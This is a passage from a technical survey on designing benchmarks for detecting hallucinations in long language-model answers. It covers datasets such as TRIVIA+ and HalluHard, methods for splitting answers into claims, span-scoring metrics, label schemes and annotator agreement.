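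No detector did especially well on TRIVIA+. The untrained judge had the highest F1, at 69.4%. It beat the trained detector and SelfCheckGPT even though Chen and colleagues gave those two an advantage by choosing their thresholds on the test set. All the detectors did worse when the reference text was longer than 5,000 characters. The judge's F1 was 62% on these texts, compared with 71% on texts under 1,000 characters. Some of that drop is expected because the long texts had fewer unfaithful answers, which tends to lower F1.

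TRIVIA+ also comes with four sets of imperfect labels. A language model acting as judge produced one set, which agreed with the human labels on 74.9% of answers. For the other three, Chen and colleagues changed about 15% of the human labels by adopting the minority votes of particular annotators, adopting minority votes at random, or flipping labels at random. Training on any of the four sets lowered the fine-tuned detector's F1 by only two or three percentage points.

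Errors in the test labels were a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues tested a judge with three examples in its prompt. Its F1 was 93% against another judge's labels but 69% against human labels. Both judges apparently used the same language model, so they would have made many of the same mistakes.

### Open questions with citations

TRIVIA+ supplies the text that an answer should agree with. When a model answers an open question from memory, the labeller has to find the evidence, which can take far longer than checking the answer against a supplied text. Fan and colleagues reduce this work in HalluHard by telling the model to cite a source for every factual claim.

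HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. For the first three subjects, an automatic judge with web search looks for the source cited for each claim and, if the source exists, reads it to check whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated. For programming, the judge looks for packages and functions that don't exist, and gives the whole answer one verdict.

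The table shows hallucination rates, in percent, for the two models with the best results:

| Model | Web search | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | no | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | yes | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

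The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that the best configuration hallucinated "in about 30 percent of cases". HalluHard counts a true claim as hallucinated if its source supports only part of it or if the citation has a wrong page number, so this figure does not mean that three in ten claims were false. The figure is also an average that combines a percentage of claims with a percentage of programming answers. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* gives about 30% for both models with web search, which understates the rate for GPT-5.2.

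Web search helped both models overall, though it made no clear difference to GPT-5.2's legal answers or Opus 4.5's code. On research questions, Fan and colleagues found that without search, 28% of GPT-5.2's claims had a bad citation and another 47% cited a real source that did not support them. With search, these figures were 6% and 46%, so nearly all the improvement came from fewer bad citations. For Opus 4.5, bad citations fell from 39% to 7%, and claims not supported by the real source they cited fell from 45% to 23%. All these models date from 2025, so the results do not show how much search helps newer ones.

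Hallucinations became more common in later turns for the three subjects with citations. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, and found that 4% to 20% of the wrong references in first answers to research questions reappeared later. But the later questions may instead have been harder, because the model playing the user was told to be specific. Rerunning the conversations with the early mistakes corrected would help separate these explanations. In programming, the hallucination rate fell as the questions narrowed from building something to fixing one function.

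HalluHard grades models and would need changes before it could test detectors on mixed answers. The judge checks five random claims per answer, but the research answers the two students examined had about twelve each, so more than half the claims would have no label. The program that extracts claims also skips anything without a citation and is instructed to leave out hedges, so the two "probably" claims about Brandvik would never be scored.

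### Hard questions

Fan and colleagues also tested what makes models answer wrongly instead of declining. They wrote 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and papers and others about invented ones. Models declined more often when the item was invented and answered wrongly more often when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains just enough about obscure items to encourage a guess.

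Obscure real subjects are therefore a good source of organic errors. They also produce mixed answers, because the model can get some facts right. Ottilie Brandvik is a convenient illustration but would be a bad benchmark question, because a real model could say nothing true about her life.

Benchmark makers can also select questions by how well models answer them. In *SEALQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) chose questions for which web search gives conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. The hardest part of the benchmark contains questions that models such as GPT-4.1 almost always got wrong. The errors are still organic, because nobody told the models to make them. But the error rate is far higher than in ordinary use, which makes detectors look more precise than they would be in practice.

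Suppose a detector catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If 30% of the claims in a benchmark are false, about 77% of the detector's flags will be right. If only 3% are false, as might be the case for a good model on familiar subjects, about 20% will be. Benchmark makers who include extra errors can still report a realistic precision, but they have to estimate the normal error rate separately and adjust for it.

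### Realistic questions and exact labels

The correct label for an answer to a realistic question is often open to dispute. In HalluHard, the two student annotators disagreed mainly about whether a source had to use the same terms as the claim or could express the same idea in other words. Both readings are reasonable, so adding annotators would not necessarily settle the disagreement. A written rule would settle it, though some people would disagree with the rule.

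Artificial tasks such as those in HalluWorld avoid disputes over whether a claim is true, because a program can check claims about the artificial world. This also makes it easy to produce new questions. But mistakes about an artificial world may not resemble mistakes about medicine or music, where a model has read thousands of related texts and can confuse one person with another.

A benchmark for detectors of errors in ordinary long answers should consist mostly of realistic questions, with a smaller artificial part as a control. If a detector does badly on the artificial part, bad labels can't be the reason. If it does well there but badly on the realistic part, either bad labels or the change of subject could be responsible, and a sample of the labels is worth rechecking.

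Programming questions seem like a good compromise, since a package either exists or doesn't. Fan and colleagues still had to judge whole answers, because a function that the judge cannot find online may be defined in the answer itself.

### Leakage into training data

Once a benchmark is public, later models may be trained on it. A model trained on the questions and reference answers will make fewer errors on them than on similar new questions. A detector or judge trained on the labelled answers may reproduce the labels without checking the claims. This second problem is worse for a detector benchmark because it directly inflates the detector's score.

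A benchmark can keep its questions and labels out of models' training data and still test what the models remember from public sources. Fan and colleagues based their research questions on papers published up to 2023 so that the models would have had a chance to learn from them.

When Chen and colleagues set aside part of the training data for validation, they kept answers about the same reference text on the same side of the split, which is good practice. But leakage also happens between benchmarks. They propose training a detector on TRIVIA+ and testing it on RAGTruth or on Dolly, another benchmark of organic errors. The question sets they used from RAGTruth and Dolly both draw on MS MARCO, which also supplies 763 of the answers in TRIVIA+. Anyone who runs this test should first remove any shared questions and passages.

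A private test set offers some protection. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Google keeps one for its factuality benchmark and that Google's own model ranked first on that benchmark. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find bad labels, so an independent group should hold the private set and let other researchers inspect a sample.

### Renewal and ageing

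Even without leakage, a benchmark can become too easy for newer models. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with thinking and web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA. SimpleQA's makers estimate that about 3% of its reference answers are wrong, so these errors could account for much of the remaining 4.9%. Vectara, which ranks models by how often they hallucinate, replaced its leaderboard's dataset with a larger and harder one for similar reasons.

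When a benchmark's questions are replaced, new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. To keep scores comparable, benchmark makers can run the same detectors on the old and new sets for a while, or keep some old questions in the new set. HalluHard's questions are partly renewed because the follow-ups depend on each model's previous answers. The drawback is that two models in the same test get different questions after the first turn.

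Stored answers also become outdated, because models make fewer and different errors as they improve. On HalluHard's research questions, a detector that only checked whether citations were correct could have caught 37% of GPT-5.2's hallucinated claims when the model had no web search, but only 12% when it did. A benchmark of older answers written without search would therefore make this detector look about three times as useful as it is for a model that searches.

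Adding new answers to the same questions takes less work than starting again, but it requires good records, because a model's name alone is not enough to reproduce a set of answers. Fan and colleagues found that temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, barely affected hallucination rates, while reasoning effort made more difference. GPT-5.2 hallucinated 46% of its legal claims with reasoning turned off and 26% at the highest setting.

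Some detectors also need access to the model that wrote the answers, either to take new samples or to read its activations. Nobody outside the TRIVIA+ team can do either with the unnamed commercial model in that benchmark. Chen and colleagues ran SelfCheckGPT with samples from Claude and a small GPT-4 model, which tests whether other models agree with an answer rather than whether the original model would repeat it.

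ReDeEP, a detector that uses a model's internal states, posed a similar difficulty. Using Llama-2-13B, it had an AUROC on RAGTruth of 0.80 for that model's own answers but 0.73 for answers from all six models. Its AUROC was 0.60 on TRIVIA+, which has no Llama answers, though long reference texts also contributed to the lower score because 22% of the answers exceeded the available memory. A benchmark for such detectors needs answers from at least one open-weight model, which researchers can keep and run again.

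### Checklist

Before labelling begins, the makers of a benchmark for long mixed answers should do the following:

- Choose subjects, answer lengths and access to web search that match how people will use the detector.
- Collect organic errors for the main test set, and keep inserted ones for checking the annotators.
- Include real but obscure subjects that have enough reliable evidence to settle most claims.
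- Label a random sample of answers that no filter has touched, and use it to estimate the normal error rate.
- Keep hedged claims and claims without citations.
- Report the number of errors from each model and each dataset, since one of them may dominate the total.
- Use several current models, including one with open weights, and save the full prompts, versions, dates and settings.
- Save a dated copy of the evidence so that others can check a label after the facts change.
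- Put all answers about the same question, conversation or source on the same side of the training and test split.
- Hold back some questions, and decide in advance what error rate or date will trigger a new set.

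## Dividing an answer into claims

Before labelling the answers, the makers of a benchmark must decide what counts as one claim, and their choice changes the score. Take this sentence about another invented composer:

> Born in Lyon in 1912, she won a state prize in 1950 for her second opera.

Suppose that only the year 1950 is wrong. A coarse division gives two claims, one about her birth and one about the prize. The second is false, so 1/2 of the claims are correct. A finer division gives five:

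1. She was born in Lyon. (true)
2. She was born in 1912. (true)
3. She won a state prize. (true)
4. She won it in 1950. (false)
5. She won it for her second opera. (true)

Now 4/5 are correct, although the sentence and its one error are the same.

A finer division can also lower the score. If the composer had never won a prize, claims 3, 4 and 5 would all be false. The finer score would fall to 2/5, while the coarse score would stay at 1/2. The one invented prize would count as three errors, and a detector that recognized it could get credit three times.

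### From text to claims

Turning an answer into claims usually takes five steps: finding the checkable statements, splitting them, restoring the context each one needs, removing duplicates, and mapping each claim back to the words it came from.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) drops opinions, instructions and signposting before checking anything. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) also cuts a sentence down to its checkable part. This step needs care in a detector benchmark, because the benchmark won't test detectors on any statement left out here.

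*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as an indivisible minimal fact about an individual or about a relationship between individuals. The claim should also be verifiable, match the original and make sense without the surrounding text. These requirements can conflict. "She won it in 1950" is hard to split further, but nobody can check it without knowing who won what. Naming the person and the prize makes the claim checkable but adds two details, either of which could be wrong.

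**Restoring context.** *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) puts details added for context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". These details come from the question, which asked about celebrities' views on the Middle East. Brackets are useful because inferred details are less reliable than the answer's own words. If whoever divides the Brandvik answer takes "she" to mean Brandvik's sister, a true statement can become a false claim, and the benchmark will count the error against the model that wrote the answer. Magomere and colleagues give their model two sentences on either side for context and instruct it to flag any sentence that still can't stand alone.

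Duplicate claims should be removed before scoring because they can distort the share of claims that are correct. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that Ronaldo played for Corinthians, where he won two trophies. Its method may extract one fact per trophy and attach the club to both, producing four pieces of information instead of three. If the club were wrong, the share correct would be 2/4 with the duplicate and 2/3 without it. A detector benchmark should still record every place a repeated claim occurs, since a detector may catch the error in one sentence and miss it in another.

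Detectors based on token probabilities or activations score the original words, so each rewritten claim must be matched to the words it came from. Dentan and colleagues cite an earlier method that could not match about 5% of its claims to the original tokens. Wang and colleagues took 6,953 claims that people had extracted from long answers and matched them to 5,020 sentences, using GPT-5.1 to judge whether a sentence implied a claim. Two annotators agreed with GPT-5.1 on 97.4% and 95.2% of 500 sampled sentence-claim pairs.

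### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore's strict splitting, which later methods built on, often removes context. In an example from *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025), splitting a biography produces the fact "He has appeared in numerous films", which doesn't identify "he".

SAFE, from 2024, added a separate step after the split to replace pronouns and phrases such as "the prize" with what they refer to. VeriScore, also from 2024, splits sentences and restores context in one step. It extracts only verifiable claims and keeps details of time and place attached to them. VeriScore would probably divide the Lyon sentence into the two coarse claims, while FActScore would probably produce something close to the five fine ones.

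Magomere and colleagues gave the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, FActScore's and VeriScore's instructions for extracting claims. On answers from PerplexityAI, the model produced an average of 10.8 claims per sentence with FActScore's instructions and 2.5 with VeriScore's. Scores based on the two sets of claims therefore have very different denominators.

There is no standard set of instructions for dividing an answer into claims. *Core* (2024) notes that the evaluation projects FActScore, WiCE and FELM each have their own. *CREDENCE* (2026), which compares how well models divide sentences, gave every model the same prompt because model-specific prompts had caused a gap of up to 0.14 on one of its quality measures.

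### TriQua and ElementCheck

TriQua, published in August 2026, aims to keep claims small without losing their context. It represents a simple fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and attaches any time, place or condition as a qualifier. A judge sees the whole fact and marks the parts that are wrong. Each triple counts as one unit and each qualifier as another:

TriQuaScore = supported units / all units, after removing duplicates

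The Lyon sentence would probably give two triples, one for the birth and one for the prize, with three qualifiers in total. Four of these five units are supported, so the score is 4/5, the same as for the five fine-grained claims, but the judge can now see what happened in 1950.

This rule works less well when the main fact is invented. A unit counts as unsupported only if it contains the words the judge marked. If the composer never won a prize and the judge marks only "state prize", the year and the opera still count as supported.

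Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared TriQua's scores with human scores for 157 biographies from FActScore. With their main model, the average difference was 0.082 for TriQua, 0.085 for RefChecker, which uses triples without qualifiers, and 0.090 for VeriScore. When they counted each TriQua fact and its qualifiers as one unit, the difference rose to 0.092. However, the human scores are percentages of FActScore's small facts, so the test favours methods that count small units and is not good evidence that small units are better.

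In a test on 200 long answers from LongFact, RefChecker extracted about 26 facts per answer, VeriScore 53 and TriQua 50, or 76 if each of TriQua's qualifiers counts separately. Two judge models judged that at least 98% of TriQua's facts followed from the text, compared with 96% to 97% of VeriScore's and 91% to 93% of RefChecker's. VeriScore's facts were the easiest to understand on their own, but VeriScore sometimes added details that were not in the text.

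Dividing a claim into parts is not always worthwhile. When Liu, Thoma and Rettinger supplied evidence for short claims, checking each claim whole gave an F1 of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for TriQua and 83.6% for VeriScore. With a smaller model, TriQua scored about four points lower than checking claims whole, partly because it was too strict: a claim counts as unsupported if any part of it is rejected.

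*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) points out that a fixed rule can also work poorly when some sentences contain many more facts than others. ElementCheck, also from August 2026, therefore checks simple sentences whole. It finds the pairs of entities that a sentence links and represents them as a graph. If the graph is connected and no two entities are more than three links apart, a model judges the whole sentence at once. Otherwise, the model checks each pair using the full sentence as context, then searches again for evidence on any pair it could not settle.

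In the Lyon sentence, the composer is linked to Lyon, 1912 and the prize, and the prize is linked to 1950 and the opera. The longest routes, such as the one from Lyon to 1950, have three links. ElementCheck would therefore check the whole sentence as one claim and reject it, giving a score of 0/1.

Wang and colleagues tested ElementCheck on answers averaging 465 words. On 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck, VeriScore and a third system had all covered, ElementCheck and VeriScore separated supported sentences from the rest about equally well, with balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on each class) of 0.738 and 0.744. ElementCheck did better when the task also required separating refuted sentences from those with too little evidence, scoring 0.571 to VeriScore's 0.518.

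The test used sentence labels, which suit ElementCheck. Wang and colleagues had to match VeriScore's claims to sentences and merge the verdicts to include it. ElementCheck also checked fewer units, at about 18 sentences per answer compared with 34 claims for VeriScore and 94 for SAFE, which makes it a reasonable way to screen long answers. TriQua's smaller units are more useful for a benchmark about finding the one wrong detail in a sentence.

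### Segments, entities and spans

MUCH divides answers without a language model. Its program starts a new segment at each punctuation mark or common function word, such as "in" or "she", but several in a row start only one segment. The same text always gives the same segments, and each segment maps exactly to the answer's tokens. Dividing the whole dataset took six seconds, or 0.2% of the time the models took to write the answers.

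The dataset has 4,873 answers in English, French, Spanish and German, with 20,751 labelled segments. Dentan and colleagues also stored the scores of the 24 most likely tokens at each position, so other researchers can test new probability-based detectors without running the models again.

MUCH's rules would cut the Lyon sentence into seven segments: "Born", "in Lyon", "in 1912", ", she won", "a state prize", "in 1950" and "for her second opera". Only "in 1950" is wrong, so the score is 6/7. But most of these segments are not really claims, since a fragment like "Born" can't be judged true or false on its own. Dentan and colleagues had to give two of their detectors eight extra tokens on either side of each token to supply the missing context.

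HalluEntity transfers the labels on FActScore's facts to the text of the original biographies. GPT-4o identified the words that each fact referred to, and Yeh and colleagues checked and corrected the results. The biographies contain 18,785 labelled units, which average 1.6 words each, and 15% of the units are hallucinated. Yeh and colleagues call the units "entities", although many are not names.

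In HalluEntity, the hallucination rate is 9% for the first six words of a sentence and 36% for the last six, so a detector could do better than chance using only word position. Entity labels are also hard to assign when every name is right but the relationship is wrong. If an answer says that Brandvik taught her sister, when in fact her sister taught her, it is not clear which word should get the label.

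Human annotators can instead mark any stretch of text they consider wrong. SHAM-Bench, from October 2026, combines 6,461 examples of such span labels from six datasets. Huang and Lane converted them to a common format, but some of the original annotators had marked as few words as possible and others longer phrases. In the Lyon sentence, one annotator might mark "1950" and another "in 1950 for her second opera".

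The choice of unit also makes a large difference to the score here. GPT-5-mini, prompted to find hallucinated spans, had an average F1 of 0.50 when Huang and Lane scored individual tokens and 0.69 when they scored sentences. Its marks overlapped 75% of the spans that humans marked, but often had different boundaries. On average, marks that were too long included 23 extra words, and marks that were too short missed 31 words.

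### Scoring spans with different boundaries

Belikova and Rykov measured how often people disagree about boundaries, using 154 English answers from Mu-SHROOM that several annotators had marked. In 22.3% of 6,280 pairs of non-identical annotations, both people marked the same number of spans and one person's spans lay inside the other's. These annotators seem to have found the same errors and disagreed only about how much text to mark.

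To see how metrics treat such disagreements, Belikova and Rykov took one annotator's spans at a time as if they were a detector's output. They scored them against either the characters that most of the other annotators had marked (the majority) or those that at least one had marked (the union). They used six metrics:

- Exact span F1 gives credit only for identical boundaries.
- Character F1 combines precision and recall over individual characters.
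- Character IoU (intersection over union) divides the number of characters in both sets of marks by the number in either.
- DetEval-1D and CLEval-1D adapt methods for locating text in images, and allow one span to match several. DetEval-1D requires at least 80% of the reference span to be covered, while CLEval-1D gives credit by the character.
- Span Coverage F1, their own proposal, gives full credit to any predicted span that lies entirely inside a reference span.

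In Span Coverage F1, precision P is the share of predicted spans that lie inside a reference span, and recall R is the share of reference spans that contain at least one predicted span. The score is 2PR/(P + R).

Suppose the reference span in the Lyon sentence is "in 1950" and a detector marks "1950". Exact span F1 is 0, character F1 is 0.73, character IoU is 0.57 and Span Coverage F1 is 1. If the detector marks "in 1950" and the reference is "1950", the first three scores stay the same but Span Coverage F1 falls to 0.

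The table shows the results on Mu-SHROOM. The "nested" column covers only cases where the held-out annotator's spans lay inside the union. The last column shows a test where the prediction was one character from each reference span.

| Metric | Majority | Union | Nested | One character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.057 |
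| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.503 | 0.031 |
| DetEval-1D | 0.574 | 0.239 | 0.281 | 0.014 |
| CLEval-1D | 0.626 | 0.559 | 0.605 | 0.057 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The same human annotations score anywhere from 0.03 to 1.00 in the "nested" column. Span Coverage F1 is 1.00 there by definition, so that score is not evidence that the metric is better. The last column shows its main weakness. Marking one character per span earned a perfect score while covering only 3.1% of the reference text. Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting it alongside an overlap metric, such as character F1. They tested human annotations, so it is unclear how often the choice of metric would change the ranking of real detectors.

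A benchmark with fixed claims avoids much of this problem. If one annotator marks "1950" and another marks "in 1950", both are labeling the same claim about the year.

### How a division goes wrong

**Lost hedges.** If "her sister probably wrote the libretto" becomes "her sister wrote the libretto", a judge will evaluate a more confident statement than the model made. A list of common hedges can catch many of these cases, but not all. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a model to extract hedges, such as "sounds familiar" and "is what comes to mind". Running a similar prompt on the answer and on its claims would show which hedges had disappeared. Each hedge can then go in its own column, as in the Brandvik table, regardless of how much credit the scoring rule later gives it.

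Dividing a sentence into claims can separate a fact from its conditions. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger give the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. RefChecker splits this into separate triples for the number, the year and the exclusion. A judge who sees only the first triple might reject it because a source that includes the overseas departments gives a different number. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses a prompt that requires every qualifier to appear in at least one of the smaller facts, but RefChecker's triples would meet that requirement and still have this problem. *The Warrant Gap* also tries checking each fact again with the full claim as context, which addresses the problem more directly.

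Dividing a text into claims can produce some that are trivial or garbled. A prompt example in *CLATTER* (2025) divides a phrase about a blue motorcycle parked by paint-chipped doors into five facts, including the trivial "the motorcycle is parked" and the garbled "the doors are paint".

Trivial claims raise the score because they are nearly always true. Suppose someone adds five trivial claims to the five Lyon claims: she was born, she won something, she wrote an opera, she wrote more than one opera, and Lyon is a place. The share of correct claims rises from 4/5 to 9/10.

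A detector's score can rise in the same way. If a detector rates the false claim about 1950 as more suspect than two of the four true ones, its AUROC is 0.50. If it also rates the five trivial claims as the least suspect, its AUROC rises to 7/9, or 0.78, although it is no better at finding the wrong year. Signs of such inflated scores include many claims per sentence and claims that are true of almost anyone.

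**Errors in the relation between claims.** Suppose an answer says that Brandvik taught at the conservatory because the opera *The Salt Road* had lost money. Both parts are true, but she had taken the job years before the opera lost money. Splitting the sentence into these two facts gives a score of 2/2 because it drops the false causal link.

Magomere and colleagues try to prevent this by having the model list relations such as cause, time, comparison and attribution before it writes the claims. For Brandvik, the benchmark would then need a third claim, that she took the job because of the loss. ElementCheck keeps the whole sentence available, which should help with relations inside it, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it only partly handles errors that span sentences.

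*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that dividing a text into claims can preserve its truth but lose what it implies. If an answer says that Brandvik entered a competition and later bought a large house, readers may infer that she won. Both claims can be true even if she did not win, so checking them separately would not reveal that the answer is misleading.

Two tests can catch many of the other failures. The first checks whether the original sentence supports each claim. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) suggests removing claims that fail, but warns that some errors will remain. The second checks whether the claims together support the original sentence. *DecMetrics* (2025) estimates this by joining the claims and using a model to compare them with the source. The two facts about Brandvik's teaching and her opera would pass the first test but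 should fail the second, because they do not establish the cause. Both tests usually rely on a model, so people should check a sample of the results.

### One published division for every detector

Benchmark makers should divide each answer into claims once, then check and publish them, so that every detector is tested on the same claims. Publishing only the prompt for dividing answers is not enough, because models can follow the same prompt differently. In Wang and colleagues' tests, VeriScore produced verdicts for an average of 56% of the sentences with GPT-5.1 and 88% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

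Small claims with restored context are the best default, because researchers can merge them later but can't recover details from a coarse label. A published record for the Lyon sentence could look like this:

| No. | Claim shown to the judge | Words in the answer | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [The composer] was born in Lyon. | "Born in Lyon" | none |
| 2 | [The composer] was born in 1912. | "in 1912" | none |
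| 3 | [The composer] won a state prize. | "won a state prize" | none |
| 4 | [The composer's state prize] was in 1950. | "in 1950" | 3 |
| 5 | [The composer's state prize] was for her second opera. | "for her second opera" | 3 |

The last column lets a scorer leave out claims 4 and 5 if claim 3 is false, so that an invented prize doesn't count as three errors. Merging claims 1 and 2 into one claim, and claims 3 to 5 into another, restores the coarse division. The record should also include any hedge and list each important relation as a separate claim.

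The third column lets detectors that score tokens use the same claims, but the benchmark must also specify how to combine token scores. Dentan and colleagues tried four ways, including the average and the maximum, and found that multiplying the scores worked best on MUCH. Some detectors divide answers themselves, and giving them ready-made claims tests only how well they check facts. To test the whole system, researchers can let it divide the answer itself, match its output to the published claims, and count any published claim it leaves out as not flagged.

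## Labelling each claim

After dividing the answers into claims, a benchmark's makers have to decide which are false. They need a set of labels, evidence to check each claim against, and a person or program to do the checking.

### Label sets

The simplest labelling scheme has two labels, "supported" and "not supported". The second covers both claims the evidence contradicts and claims it doesn't mention, which may still be true.

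In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) kept the two cases apart. Their benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, contains claims from 170 answers by eleven models to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. The checkable claims had these labels:

| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 929 | 53% |
| Refuted | 250 | 14% |
| Not enough information | 559 | 32% |

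Merging the last two labels would raise the apparent share of false claims from 14% to 47%. The annotators had pages to read for all but two claims in the benchmark, so searches that returned nothing can explain at most two of the 559 undetermined claims.

Merging also distorts detector scores. Suppose 280 of the 559 claims are true. A perfect detector would flag the 529 false claims, but its recall under the merged labels would be only 65%, because those labels also count the 280 true claims as errors.

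A judge can confuse claims that the evidence contradicts with claims it doesn't address, even when the judge's instructions list three labels. *LLMpedia* (2026) therefore allows the label "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. Without this rule, a judge tends to mark unaddressed claims as refuted, which inflates the measured rate of false claims. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that judges underuse the labels for insufficient and mixed evidence even when those labels are available.

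Claims with several parts need a rule too. Suppose only the year is wrong in "she won a state prize in 1950 for her second opera". Under the judge prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the whole claim would be labelled refuted, because one contradicted part is enough. A prompt in *Cherry-pick Override* reserves that label for claims in which every important part is wrong. If the sources confirmed the prize and the year but didn't mention the opera, the label under a judge prompt in *ElementCheck* would be "not enough evidence", which the prompt also uses when sources conflict.

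A "partial" label keeps more information but is hard to apply consistently. *GANDR* (2026), a system for legal answers, labels problem claims as partial, unsupported or miscited. Its verdicts flagged claims that needed attention with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.88, but matched the human annotators' exact label only 46% of the time. Splitting answers into small claims makes "partial" mostly unnecessary, since each part gets its own label.

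A detector benchmark should label supported, contradicted, undetermined and conflicting claims separately. It also needs a way to set aside statements that nobody can check, such as value judgements and a model's remarks about what it could not discuss. These made up 9% of the claims in JSFactCheckBench. Anyone who prefers two labels can merge the categories later.

### Evidence, dates and conflicting sources

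A claim's label can depend on the evidence used to check it. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used the same judge to check biography claims against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. For models that wrote long answers, the share of supported claims was about 20 percentage points lower with Wikipedia. The verdicts from the two sources matched on only about three quarters of the claims.

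*FactAlign* (2024) had earlier reported that replacing Google Search with Wikipedia made very little difference to SAFE's results. It based this on correlations of 0.93 between the two sources' counts of supported claims and 0.82 between their counts of unsupported claims. But these correlations would stay high even if Wikipedia supported half as many claims in every answer, so they can't show that the two sources give the same error rate.

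Niwa and colleagues drew up a list of 1,397 acceptable web domains before searching, including those of government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. They left out two fact-checking sites because these might have revealed the verdict. Annotators recorded the page and passage behind each supported or refuted label. Each claim also has a reference date, normally the day its evidence was collected, because the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time. Without a date, a detector could be marked wrong for using a newer tax rule.

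Negative claims need a separate rule. One claim was that Japan's weather agency had not announced that extreme heat would begin in April 2024, and few pages would state this. Niwa and colleagues label such a claim "supported" if none of the pages found for it mentions an announcement. This is an exception to the principle that a missing mention proves nothing. The exception is reasonable for official announcements, which newspapers would probably report, but not for an obscure composer's private life.

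When sources conflict, counting them is a poor way to choose. Suppose a parish register gives Brandvik's birth year as 1871, while three websites give 1873, all copied from the same encyclopedia. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* prompts the judge to report the conflict and not let the number of copied passages outweigh other evidence. *CAAFC* (2026) has annotators choose the stronger of two pieces of evidence, partly by how recent it is, and then judge the claim by that piece alone. Preferring recent evidence works well for a city's population, but a newer website is not better evidence of a birth year than the register.

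Experts may also disagree about what the evidence shows. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) warn that a paper can support a claim that the wider scientific literature does not. Annotators should label a claim "conflicting" if experts dispute it, and record the main sources on each side. Labelling it false would penalize a detector for not matching the annotators' opinion. "Most historians think that X" is a separate claim, which may be clearly true or false even when historians dispute X.

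The guidelines in *VeriTrail* (2025) separate disputed evidence from an annotator's own doubts. The "conflicting" label is for claims that seem about equally likely to be supported or refuted. An annotator who sees only one plausible label, but isn't sure the evidence is strong enough, chooses the closest label and marks it "uncertain".

### Human annotators

Three annotators labelled every claim in JSFactCheckBench, spending about three minutes each, at a total cost of $7.50 per claim. If one annotator chose "supported" or "refuted" and the others chose "not enough information", the final label was the one annotator's choice, because it came with a passage as evidence. This rule makes sense when evidence is hard to find, but it also lets one person's misreading decide the label.

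Two more people then relabelled 50 of the claims, and both of their labels matched the original on 94% of them. However, Niwa and colleagues gave them the passages used for the original labels, so this check could not reveal evidence that the first annotators had overlooked.

Percentage agreement can look high just because most claims are true. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this by comparing two annotators' agreement with what chance would produce:

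κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each label 90% of claims true. If they assigned those labels at random, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of claims. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

In the study by Amatya and colleagues, two authors independently labelled a sample of 300 claims from long answers. They agreed on 78% of the claims that both had judged against web evidence, with a κ of 0.50. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two trained annotators reached 0.83 on about 8,800 small items from the work of AI research agents, then discussed every disagreement until their labels matched completely. The 0.83 measures reliability, but the later full agreement does not, because the discussion was meant to produce it.

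Even experts can mislabel claims in their own fields. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from long research reports in their fields, and hid test claims with known answers among them. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. About four fifths of the test claims contained planted errors, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%. The specialists must have missed at least about a quarter of the planted errors. This doesn't mean that 39% of their ordinary labels were wrong.

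The specialists did much better when they could review an AI agent's verdict and evidence. Their accuracy on the tests rose to 90.9% after three rounds with increasingly capable agents. In the first round, a correct agent helped them fix 22.4% of the test labels, while a wrong agent misled them on 2.8%.

Adjudicators can also make mistakes. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), two annotators reviewed each disputed case to decide whether the original label was wrong, the model was wrong or the case was ambiguous. An extra round of checking led to 65 revised annotations in 106 cases.

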